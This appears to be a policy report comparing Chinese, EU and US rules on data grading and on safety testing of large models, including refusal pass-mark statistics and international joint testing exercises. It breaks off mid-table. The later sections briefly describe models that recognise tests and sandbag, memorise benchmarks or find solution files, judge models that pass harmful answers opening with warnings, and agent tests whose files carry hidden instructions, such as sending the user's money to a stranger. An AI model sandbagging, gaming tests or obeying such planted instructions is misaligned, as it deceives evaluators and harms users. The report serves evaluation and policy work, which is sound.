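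A Chinese grader would place the file under healthcare and then consider the harm. A leak could devastate the patients, but that harm alone would only earn the grade "general". For a higher grade, the Guangdong guide requires personal information on 1 million people or sensitive personal information on 100,000, and the file covers only 12,000 patients. However, the file also contains genomes, and the guide classes genetic data as important regardless of how many people it covers. Because the whole file takes the highest grade of any data in it, the file is important data. This result is provisional, because the guide is a voluntary text from a provincial association and a national catalogue for medicine could override it.

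Two thresholds based on the number of people also apply to the Chinese hospital, regardless of the data's grade. CAC's 2024 rules on data exports normally require a government security assessment for sending abroad the sensitive personal information of 10,000 or more people in a year. The hospital's 12,000 records would need one even without the genomes. Separate rules on human genetic resources require a security review before anyone gives foreigners sequencing data on more than 500 people, and the hospital's 300 genomes fall below that threshold.

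In the EU, all 12,000 records and the genomes are special-category data, so the hospital needs an exception under Article 9. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so any transfer there needs another legal basis, such as standard contractual clauses.

In the United States, the file counts as bulk data both because it contains health data on more than 10,000 people and because it contains the genomes of more than 100. In one DOJ example, a medical facility hires an IT company from a country of concern and gives it access to bulk health data. That contract is "restricted", which means it may go ahead if the facility meets federal security requirements. If the company had access to bulk genomic data, the contract would be "prohibited", even if the data were encrypted. In another DOJ example, a cloud provider breaks the rule by employing IT staff in a country of concern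 who can access only encrypted genomic data.

The table shows what happens when the file changes slightly.

| File | China (Guangdong guide) | EU | US, with a China-based contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 records, no genomes | General | Special category | Not bulk |
| 12,000 records, no genomes | General | Special category | Bulk, contract restricted |
| 12,000 records, 90 genomes | Important | Special category | Bulk, contract restricted |
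| 12,000 records, 300 genomes | Important | Special category | Bulk, contract prohibited |
| 12,000 records, 300 genomes, all anonymised | Important | Non-personal | Bulk, contract prohibited |

The American result depends on the number of people whose genomes are in the file, and adding eleven genomes to the file with 90 would move it from restricted to prohibited. The European result depends on the kind of data and on whether anyone can identify the patients. The last row assumes that the anonymisation satisfies EU law, which is hard to achieve with a genome. The Chinese result depends on the kind of data only because the guide lists genetic data, and a different catalogue could add a threshold for the number of people or leave genetic data out.

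In all three systems, the most sensitive part of a mixed file tends to determine how the whole file is treated. China applies its highest-grade rule, the United States applies the lowest threshold to combined data, and in the EU the GDPR in effect covers a mixed file when its personal data is inseparable from the rest. A hospital in any of the three can therefore reduce the restrictions it faces by storing the genomes separately and giving the contractor access only to the other records.

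### Is a crosswalk enough?

A crosswalk, a table that matches one country's data classification levels to another's, is a relatively easy solution because no country has to change its law and officials can revise the table whenever a rule changes. ISO/IEC 27002 suggests matching levels according to the protection each requires, not their names.

The crosswalk works fairly well for safeguards. The Guangdong guide recommends encryption, access control and logging for important data, and the American security requirements for restricted contracts include comparable measures. A hospital operating in both countries could prepare one set of controls and use the crosswalk to show which clause each control satisfies.

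A conversion table does not work for the grades themselves. The EU treats the 12,000 patient records as special-category data with or without the 90 genomes, but China grades them as general without the genomes and important with them. A table therefore cannot convert "special category" into a single Chinese grade. It also cannot convert "general" into a single EU category, because that grade covers both the patient records without genomes, which are special-category data in the EU, and a factory's canteen orders, which are non-personal data there.

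A crosswalk table is much more useful if it maps each country's rules instead of its labels. An entry might correctly read "genetic data: important in China; bulk in the United States above 100 people". To use that entry, whoever receives a file must know which kinds of data it contains, the number of people for each kind and the history of earlier transfers. A label such as "important" or "special category" doesn't include that information.

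It would therefore be better to standardise the record that accompanies the data. Each country could then work out its own grade from the same description.

| Field in the record | Use in China | Use in the EU | Use in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of data present | Catalogues of important data | Special categories | Which threshold applies |
| People or devices, for each kind | Scale | "Large-scale" duties | Bulk or not |
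| Identifiability | Whether it is personal information | Whether the GDPR applies | None for the bulk test |
| Precision and area covered | Precision and region | Whether a person is identifiable | Location within 1,000 metres; listed sites |
| Origin and processing history | Source; derived data | Original purpose and legal basis | Whether the recipient collected the data itself |
| Recipient and earlier transfers | Export assessment | Destination country | Links to a country of concern; 12-month total |

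Much of this record already exists in the Guangdong guide, which includes a form where hospitals enter the data's source, number of records, coverage, precision, purpose and export status. The form also asks for the IP address of the system holding the data and the contact details of the person responsible for its security. An international version should leave out those two details because an intruder could use them to begin an attack.

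### What countries could share

Countries need a shared vocabulary, and it is the easiest part to align. Huld and Linklaters translate the middle Chinese grade, 重要数据, as "important data", while the English text from Code of China has "key data", so a reader could take them for two grades. China opened 22 draft national standards on basic data vocabulary for comment in April 2026, according to China Daily's *Opinions sought for data terms standards* (2026), so shared definitions could be proposed while the Chinese terms are still open to change.

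Classification by form should also work across countries, because whether a file is a spreadsheet or a set of scans does not depend on security policy. Under a Chinese standard in force since September 2026, companies divide data assets into structured, semi-structured and unstructured data, with 15 finer classes, as 李 (2026) reports in *数据资产分类、登记有规可依 两项国家标准9月1日起施行*.

Provenance records, which trace where data came from and what people did to it, also have an international basis in PROV, a general model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. These records are directly useful in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to account for the origin of their training data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection.

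An international standard could fix the steps for grading data and the rows and columns of the harm table, and let each country fill in the cells through a national annex. The steps are to list the data, classify it, describe it by the agreed factors, assess the harm to each possible victim, take the highest result and review it when the data changes. Chinese authorities already reuse this method across sectors. 农业农村数据分类分级指南, a draft guide for agriculture, cites GB/T 43697 and sets out classification methods, grading rules and a procedure.

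The blanks would matter a great deal. A European annex would have to raise the grades in the bottom row, because harm to individuals is the main concern of EU data law. Two countries could then follow the same standard and still give one file opposite grades. They could at least see which cell caused the difference, and a company could document its reasoning once for both.

China has a motive to offer its procedure abroad. Chinese cybersecurity scholars 单博深 and 左晓栋 (2024) argue in *国标《数据安全技术 数据分类分级规则》分析与解读* that the standard, GB/T 43697, will help China respond to pressure from international rule-making on data. This motive may make other governments wary of a text derived from the Chinese standard, so a neutral draft with the harm table left empty would probably have a better chance of being accepted.

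Before adopting any of this, a committee should test whether assessors in several countries agree on grades. It could have them all grade the same fifty file descriptions using one country's annex, and count how often their grades match. If they often disagreed, the procedure would need tighter definitions.

### What resists

The harm thresholds and the lists of important data are harder to align, because governments wrote them partly with each other in mind. Under Annex G, companies consider whether another country could use the data to prepare a military attack on China. The American rule names China as a country of concern. It also lists sensitive government locations for which it covers precise location data at any volume. To agree on a common list, each side would have to discuss its most sensitive data with the country it most wants to keep that data from.

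The first readiness test is not met here, because neither side would gain from any common choice. If China adopted the American figure of 1,000 people for biometric data, its financial firms would have to treat collections one hundredth the current size as important. If the United States adopted 100,000, it would permit transfers that it now considers dangerous. The two countries would also save little jointly to fund a side payment, because the country that receives the data would still restrict its own exports. Trade law's exceptions for national security make agreement harder by leaving governments room to keep such rules.

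Getting countries to publish their data classifications is a more realistic aim than getting them to agree on common ones. A foreign company can follow even a strict list if it is published, and under CAC's 2024 rules each published Chinese catalogue also shows which data is not important. The EU and China opened a channel for talks on cross-border data flows in August 2024, after European companies had complained that they could not tell what counted as important data. Some of the drafting is also open. In April 2026 a body under China's industry ministry invited experts and organisations to help write association standards on identifying important data in four areas, including machine tools, according to SESEC's *Call for Co-Drafters*.

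### When the data trains a model

China has a separate standard for training data, GB/T 45652-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. It sets security requirements for the data that developers use to pre-train and fine-tune generative AI, and for how they handle it. It mainly covers whether data may be used for training, whereas a grade under GB/T 43697 reflects the harm a leak would cause. Developers need to check both, because a lawful training set can still be graded as important data.

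China's basic safety requirements for generative AI also cover training data, and some of those rules would be easier to harmonise than others. Before collecting from a source, a developer must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Any country could use the sampling method and keep the same record of sources. But the definition of illegal content includes incitement to subvert state power, and few democracies would accept China's interpretation of it.

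If the hospital's contractor wanted to fine-tune a model on the 12,000 records in China, it would need each patient's separate consent or another legal basis under the same requirements. The records would also still be graded as important data. In some sectors, regulators pay attention to the use of data for training itself. For example, a data-export list for the Guangdong free-trade zone, available on the website of China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), covers training data for self-driving models.

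The American rule can apply to models trained on restricted data as well as to the data itself. In one of DOJ's examples, the US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans, and the chatbot can reproduce that data when users prompt it. Selling the parent company subscriptions to the chatbot is a prohibited transaction, even though the subsidiary doesn't transfer the dataset itself.

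GB/T 43697 has an annex on grading derived data, which it defines to include data that companies produce by statistical processing or mining. A broad reading of that definition could include a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A model that can reproduce patient records should arguably have the same grade as those records, while one that retains only general patterns could have a lower grade. To tell them apart, a standard on grading models would have to wait for an agreed test of how much training data a user can extract.

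## Aligning safety assessments of large models

A safety assessment has four layers: a list of hazards, a test method, a threshold and a consequence for failing. Data grading also has lists and thresholds, but no test method. China's national standard, for example, lists promoting terrorism as a hazard. Testers ask the model a few hundred questions that it should refuse, and the service does not comply if the model refuses fewer than 95% of them.

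The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) has been in force since 1 November 2025. It mainly targets public-facing services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

In the EU, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties for this class. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the 10^25 mark within a few years, in a statement published with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

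The third text is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network completed it in July 2026 for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models.

| Layer | China's standard | EU code | Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 31 risks in five groups | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | None; the evaluator decides what to measure |
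| Test method | Minimum question banks and sample sizes | Duties on the quality of testing | Steps for running automated tests |
| Threshold | At least 90% acceptable output, at least 95% correct refusals, at most 5% wrong refusals | Each developer sets its own, with a safety margin | None |
| Consequence | Non-compliance, which bears on filing with regulators | Restrict, fix or withdraw the model | None |

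### Which hazards countries have in common

Eight of China's 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values" and nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of others, such as privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and unreliable content that doesn't help the user, apply to services such as medical information, where mistakes matter more.

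The EU code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

These lists barely overlap. None of China's 31 items names cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, although the items on terrorism, national security and legally prohibited content could cover some dangerous requests. Harmful manipulation also differs from China's concern with public opinion. A model that gives one user a true account of an embarrassing event may "harm the national image", which China's list forbids, without manipulating anyone.

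Rules on political content differ by design, so better measurement won't align them. China's standard includes a bank of questions about the country's political system, history and heroic martyrs, which a model must answer without violating core values. Few other governments would want to adopt this requirement, and China is unlikely to drop it for the sake of a common test.

A committee can't cut the first of the five groups entirely, though, because alongside incitement to subvert state power it contains terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which most countries restrict in some form. The committee would have to split the group item by item, and do much the same with the nine kinds of discrimination. Equality laws elsewhere commonly cover gender, age and ethnicity, but less often regional origin and occupation.

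Cyber, biological and chemical misuse offer more common ground, because every government is worse off if a model helps someone abroad make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The evidence for overlap is strongest between Europe and the United States. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). That October Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help US agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the first product of the company's partnership with a centre at NIST (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

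China's position is less clear. A 2024 framework from its cybersecurity standards committee covers risks from applying AI in the network and physical domains, among others, according to SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024). But the national standard sets no separate test for weapons or hacking. A proposal to China could start with definitions alone. The EU code has a usable definition of cyber and weapons risks, based on whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the harm they could do.

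Tests for these hazards are difficult to align because governments keep them secret. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House did not disclose its framework document or the metrics. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that Canada's AI safety institute favours openness about methods but would withhold datasets on cyber and weapons risks. The test questions are therefore hardest to publish for the hazards that are easiest to agree on. A standard could still define the hazard and the form of the test while letting each laboratory keep its questions secret.

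### What each test method requires

China's method consists mostly of numerical requirements. The main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each risk involving core values or discrimination and 20 on each other risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions and have people judge the answers. In another test of at least 1,000 questions, keyword filters or classification models judge the answers. Two further banks, each with at least 500 questions, cover what the model should refuse and what it should answer. The should-answer bank is needed because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of these two banks.

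A single score for all hazards can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose the refusal bank has 500 questions, including the minimum of 20 on terrorism. A model that answers those 20 and refuses the other 480 has a refusal rate of 96% and passes. If the testers draw 300 of the 500 questions at random, it still passes about 95% of the time.

Reporting each hazard separately would fix this and make the results more useful abroad. A foreign regulator could use the terrorism score and ignore the one for harming the national image. But 20 questions are too few for a reliable score on each hazard. A model that refuses 19 of 20 could have a true refusal rate from about 76% to 99%.

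The standard doesn't supply the questions, so a company that assesses its own service can write its own, and two companies' scores may differ because one wrote easier questions. A common Chinese benchmark may change this. In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build one, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, using automated stress tests and human oversight. It will cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard, which the centre helped to draft, has the same number of each, so the benchmark probably uses the same list.

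The EU code sets qualitative requirements for tests rather than numerical ones. Tests must be reproducible, and their results must hold both within the test and outside it. Developers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability by improving prompts, adding tools, allowing more computing time or training it further. This elicitation must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, since a poor prompt can make a capable model look harmless.

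The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Testers should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Independent external testers must also evaluate the model, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The developer then reports to the EU's AI Office, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

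Duties like these can apply to companies anywhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) assesses eight developers against the EU elicitation duty, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. This kind of assessment measures how well a company tests its models, so it doesn't require agreement on which political answers are acceptable.

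### The network's steps for an automated test

The network's guidance is more practical and builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, about automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guidance follows the first two but excludes the interpretation of results.

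An evaluator starts by writing down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure. "Cyber risk", for instance, is too vague, because knowing hacking terms is different from being able to break into a network, and a quiz measures only knowledge of the terms. If an ability has several components, the evaluator should measure them separately.

Evaluators should next choose existing tests that fit. They should read the questions where they can and check that the difficulty suits the models. When every leading model scores 98%, the test can no longer distinguish between them. A human baseline also helps evaluators interpret the results, because a score of 10% might be dismal or might be higher than most experts achieve.

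If an evaluator tries forty prompts on the same questions during elicitation and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The guidance therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large test could use a smaller share for tuning.

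Finally, evaluators must check the grader, which is often another language model. The guidance calls for comparing its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Small grading errors can change the result when a model is close to the pass threshold. If a model refuses 96% of forbidden questions but the grader mistakes 2% of those refusals for answers, the measured refusal rate is about 94.1%, and the model fails a 95% threshold.

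Laboratories that follow every step of the guidance may still get different scores for the same model. The guidance specifies identical scoring criteria for every comparison, but it allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Two laboratories may also access the same model through different hosting companies, which can affect its performance. A country that wants comparable scores would have to fix more of the settings than the guidance does.

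Its exclusions are the biggest limit on its use as a common method. It leaves out:

- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses, including automated tests of refusal;
- tests of agents;
- tests that need a specialist to judge whether the model works at a professional level;
- propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's performance at a task.

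China's 95% mark is based on a refusal test, and the EU code lists red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of suitable methods. The network has therefore agreed on a method for measuring capabilities, but not yet on several of the safety tests that the two regimes use.

Some of these gaps may close. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents, and in November 2026 NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February. Measuring uplift well requires many participants. Suppose 60 people attempt a laboratory planning task with a model's help and 60 with only a search engine, and 12 succeed in the first group but 6 in the second. The model seems to double the success rate, from 10% to 20%, yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points. A standard on uplift would need to address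 the number of participants, or laboratories will keep publishing studies too small to show whether a model helps.

There is also disagreement about whether average accuracy is the right measure. In a comment on AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. For example, an AI assistant that gives the right dose nine times out of ten and a dangerous dose the tenth time is 90% accurate, but a hospital would not consider it reliable.

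Members of the network already agree on several points that a formal standard could adopt. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists clear objectives, repeatable methods, estimates of uncertainty and a separate description of each test. Members also think evaluators should consider different languages, because safeguards may work in one and fail in another. China's standard requires question banks to cover every language that a service supports, so the sponsors of all three texts could probably agree on this point quickly. Members have not yet agreed on how flexible a report template should be.

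ISO and IEC are working at a more general level through SC 42, which is writing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. An overview of testing was published in 2025 as a technical specification, a lighter document than a full international standard, and the part on red-teaming was still being drafted that year. In its outline for a zero draft on testing, NIST proposes a framework for turning an organisation's objectives into requirements and then into tests, and notes that some properties can be tested in theory but not feasibly in practice. Neither the series nor the outline would give regulators a pass mark, but ISO work could still matter in Europe because the EU code allows developers to rely on international standards to the extent that they cover its provisions.

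### Tests that models learn or recognise

Any shared test may soon stop working, because developers train models on text from the internet, which can include published questions and their answers. The network also warns in its guidance that models may search for answers online or find solution files left in the test environment. In each case, a model can improve its score without becoming safer.

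This objection rules out a fixed public list of questions, but a standard can specify how to write a test without publishing the test. China's standard already does this by setting the size and coverage of the question banks and requiring updates at least once a month, so there is no single official list for a model to memorise.

In the United States, NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the data is exclusive to the programme. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary, that the programme will expand in four phases, and that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tasks.

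Private test questions are hard to keep secret, because a laboratory often has to send them to the developer's servers to run the test, and the developer could keep them. The EU code bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without the evaluators' express permission. A common standard could copy that rule.

When laboratories keep their test questions private, nobody can see whether one laboratory's questions are harder than another's. Laboratories could check by testing the same few reference models, such as fixed versions of openly downloadable ones. If a reference model refuses 96% of the questions in one laboratory and 92% in another, the second laboratory's questions are probably harder, and its scores for new models need adjusting before comparison. The adjustment is only approximate, because a question that is hard for one model may be easy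 for another.

Recognition is harder to deal with than memorisation. A model that has never seen a question may still notice that the situation looks like a test and behave better than it would with a real user. It may also hide a dangerous ability, which is called sandbagging. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should report any sign of such awareness that a model puts into words. The absence of these signs proves little, however, and measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

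No test standard can currently remove this doubt, but a standard can require realistic conditions and more evidence of safety than a good score. The EU code adds monitoring after release, including access for independent evaluators, which gives regulators a chance to see behaviour the original tests missed.

### The arithmetic of a pass mark

China's standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of all 31 risks. A reference appendix adds that the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. A sample of a few hundred questions can't measure a model as precisely as these figures suggest.

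Suppose a laboratory asks 500 forbidden questions and the model refuses 476 of them, or 95.2%. The model passes. To find which true refusal rates are compatible with that score, a statistician can use the Wilson interval, which behaves better near 100% than the simple "plus or minus" formula. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

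$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For p = 0.952 and n = 500, this gives 94.9% plus or minus 1.9 points, or about 93.0% to 96.8%. The pass mark lies well inside that range. If the model's true rate is exactly 95.2% and two laboratories each draw 500 fresh questions of equal difficulty, they will reach opposite verdicts about 46% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

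China's minimum sample for this test is 300 questions, so a model passes if it gets no more than 15 wrong. The table compares how often a model would pass with 300 questions and with 1,500.

| True refusal rate | Passes with 300 questions | Two laboratories disagree, 300 questions | Passes with 1,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 28% | 40% | 5% |
| 95% | 57% | 49% | 53% |
| 96% | 85% | 26% | 98% |
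| 97% | 98% | 4% | Over 99% |

With 300 questions, a model that should fail has more than a one-in-four chance of passing, and a company can improve its odds by retesting. Adding questions makes the result much more reliable, except for a model exactly on the mark. Requiring a model to pass both refusal tests also compounds the chance of error. A model that truly refuses 96% of forbidden questions and 4% of legitimate ones meets both marks but would pass both tests only about 72% of the time.

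Following the network's advice on elicitation makes scores from small tests less precise. If an evaluator uses three quarters of a 500-question bank for tuning, 125 questions remain for the reported score. A result of 119 out of 125 is again 95.2%, but the interval widens to about 90% to 98%. A standard that requires both good elicitation and a precise score therefore has to require a larger bank.

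China's standard requires much larger samples for training data. People must check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. At that sample size, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points. Using a sample closer to that size for the refusal test would be a technical change and would not alter what China forbids.

Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat every question as independent, whereas a model may pass or fail twenty variations on one theme together. NIST has proposed a statistical model that handles this more carefully and applied it to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

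Countries could share a rule for handling uncertainty while setting their own pass marks. For example, with 500 questions and a pass mark of 95%, a model that refuses 485 or more passes because its whole uncertainty interval lies at or above 95%, and one that refuses 465 or fewer fails. Anything from 466 to 484 is too close to call and should lead to a larger test. A cautious regulator can treat these results as failures, while one that wants to encourage new services can treat them as passes. A standard should openly allow for this political choice instead of hiding it in the sample size.

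Agreement on the safety threshold itself is much further off. The EU code doesn't set a common one. Each developer defines tiers of capability for each risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and justifies where the risk becomes unacceptable. The tiers must be measurable, but two companies can choose different ones. This suits a field that lacks settled measures, though it lets companies set much of the standard they are assessed against.

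Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that there is no universal standard for pass marks and suggests two substitutes. Evaluators can list failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, then fix and retest the system until they find no more of them. They can also compare the system with its previous version, a similar system or a person doing the same job. The first approach would suit a short list of catastrophic hazards, but evaluators would still need to specify a sample size. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 300 questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is a lot for a service that answers millions of questions a day.

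Comparative thresholds are better suited to an international text because governments can require that a model be no more dangerous than a reference model without agreeing on an absolute level of risk. The EU code already accepts a version of this approach, letting a new model skip the outside evaluation if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on relevant capability tests and no other evidence suggests that it is riskier. However, governments first have to agree that the reference model was safe enough.

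### What should follow from a failure

Consequences are a matter for national law, and the two regimes impose them at different points. In China, providers of services that can shape public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with regulators. The national standard, which is formally voluntary, supports that filing. SESEC predicted in 2024 that such standards would very probably become mandatory. CSET's translators are less sure about enforcement, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly.

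A signatory to the EU's code of practice that finds a risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risk again. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

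Countries can benefit from each other's tests without having the same penalties, but they need to know when a result is no longer valid. Within weeks of a test, a company may change the model's weights, its filters or the tools it can use. China's standard requires a new in-house assessment after "important" updates but doesn't define "important". The EU code's rule on similarly safe models is more exact because it compares test scores, known changes in capabilities or safeguards, and the ways the model could cause harm.

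A shared standard could list the changes to a model that invalidate a safety test result, and require every test report to state the exact version tested, the safeguards that were switched on and the date. Countries would not have to change what they forbid, and a regulator abroad could tell whether the report still applies to the model on sale.

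## Getting one country's test results accepted in another

Suppose a laboratory in Seoul tests a model for cyber misuse and the developer sends the report to a regulator in Ottawa. Under mutual recognition, the regulator would accept the report instead of running its own test. South Korea and Canada would first have to take five steps.

| Step | What can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
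| 1. Agree the method | The text leaves prompts, limits or scoring open | Both laboratories follow the text but report different scores |
| 2. Accredit the laboratories | Assessors check records and procedures but not skill at testing models | One accredited laboratory keeps reporting lower scores than the others |
| 3. Compare the laboratories on the same model | The trial is too easy, or the laboratories compare notes before reporting | Scores match in the trial but diverge on the next model |
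| 4. Fix a reporting format | The form omits a setting that changes the score | The foreign regulator can't reproduce the result and asks for more files |
| 5. Have regulators accept the report | National law requires a domestic test, or the regulator distrusts the laboratory | The developer submits the report and still has to repeat the test |

Countries can base accreditation on ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Assessors from an accreditation body check a laboratory's staff, equipment, records and methods, and national accreditation bodies already accept each other's decisions under a worldwide arrangement. But these bodies accredit laboratories for particular test methods, and AI has few settled methods. Many kinds of organisation might apply for accreditation. Australia, for example, drew on five outside groups for the 2025 exercise described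 below, including a national research agency, a university institute and a security company (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

Most of the evidence on how laboratories compare comes from the evaluation network. It grew out of a statement of intent from the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a notice on a Cypriot website. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and made the UK its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

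China is not a member of the network, and the United States has a political reason to keep it out. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering authoritarian influence among the aims of American participation.

### The 2024 pilot: one model in three laboratories

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores side by side.

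| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), first result | 89.9% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In Singapore's first run, the model got one mathematics problem in ten wrong, compared with about one in 28 in the American run. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Even after they corrected for this, a regulator with a 95% pass mark would have passed the model on the American and Singaporean results and failed it on the British result.

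Laboratories in other fields use a simple ratio to judge whether a gap like this matters. With scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 95% margins of error $U_1$ and $U_2$, it is

$$d = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{U_1^2 + U_2^2}}$$

If d is above 1, the gap between the two scores is unlikely to be due to chance. The ± figures for GSM8K match standard errors for its 1,319 questions, so the 95% margins are about twice as large, at 1.2 points for the UK and 1.0 for the US. Dividing the 1.6-point gap by the combined margin of 1.56 gives a d just over 1. Because both teams used the same questions, the gap probably comes from their set-ups, perhaps from the different worked examples the UK team gave the model.

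For SQuAD2.0 the ratio is about 9, but the teams deliberately used different set-ups. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, the British with no worked examples and the Singaporeans with four. None of the three scores is wrong, but the American one is closer to the most the model can do, and the British one is closer to what it does with little help. A recognition agreement would have to specify which of these the test should measure.

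The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. Network members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### The second exercise: ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards hold in different languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Every member except the United States took part. Most of the other institutes judged the answers in their own languages, and Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin.

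On average, human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. A third model judged the same answers, and its verdicts differed from the annotators' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They usually differed because an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, and the tested model gave some cautions but explained what the test requires. The judge model accepted this answer even though the human annotator did not.

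Even if the judging were perfect, a test could be based on laws that don't apply in the country receiving the results. One prompt meant to test copyright protection involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which came out of copyright in Canada in 2016. The Canadian annotators pointed out that a request to copy it there breaks no law. A regulator that receives a foreign score on "intellectual property violations" therefore needs to know which country's law the questions were based on.

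### The 2025 exercise on agents

The third exercise, summarised in July 2025, was the largest. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that, again, every member except the United States took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on hacking.

Singapore's strand covered nine languages, each with 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, an ordinary request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were ordinary requests that were unclear or carried a hidden risk. In one, the user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. Refusing a harmless task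 counted as a failure.

| Measure | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|
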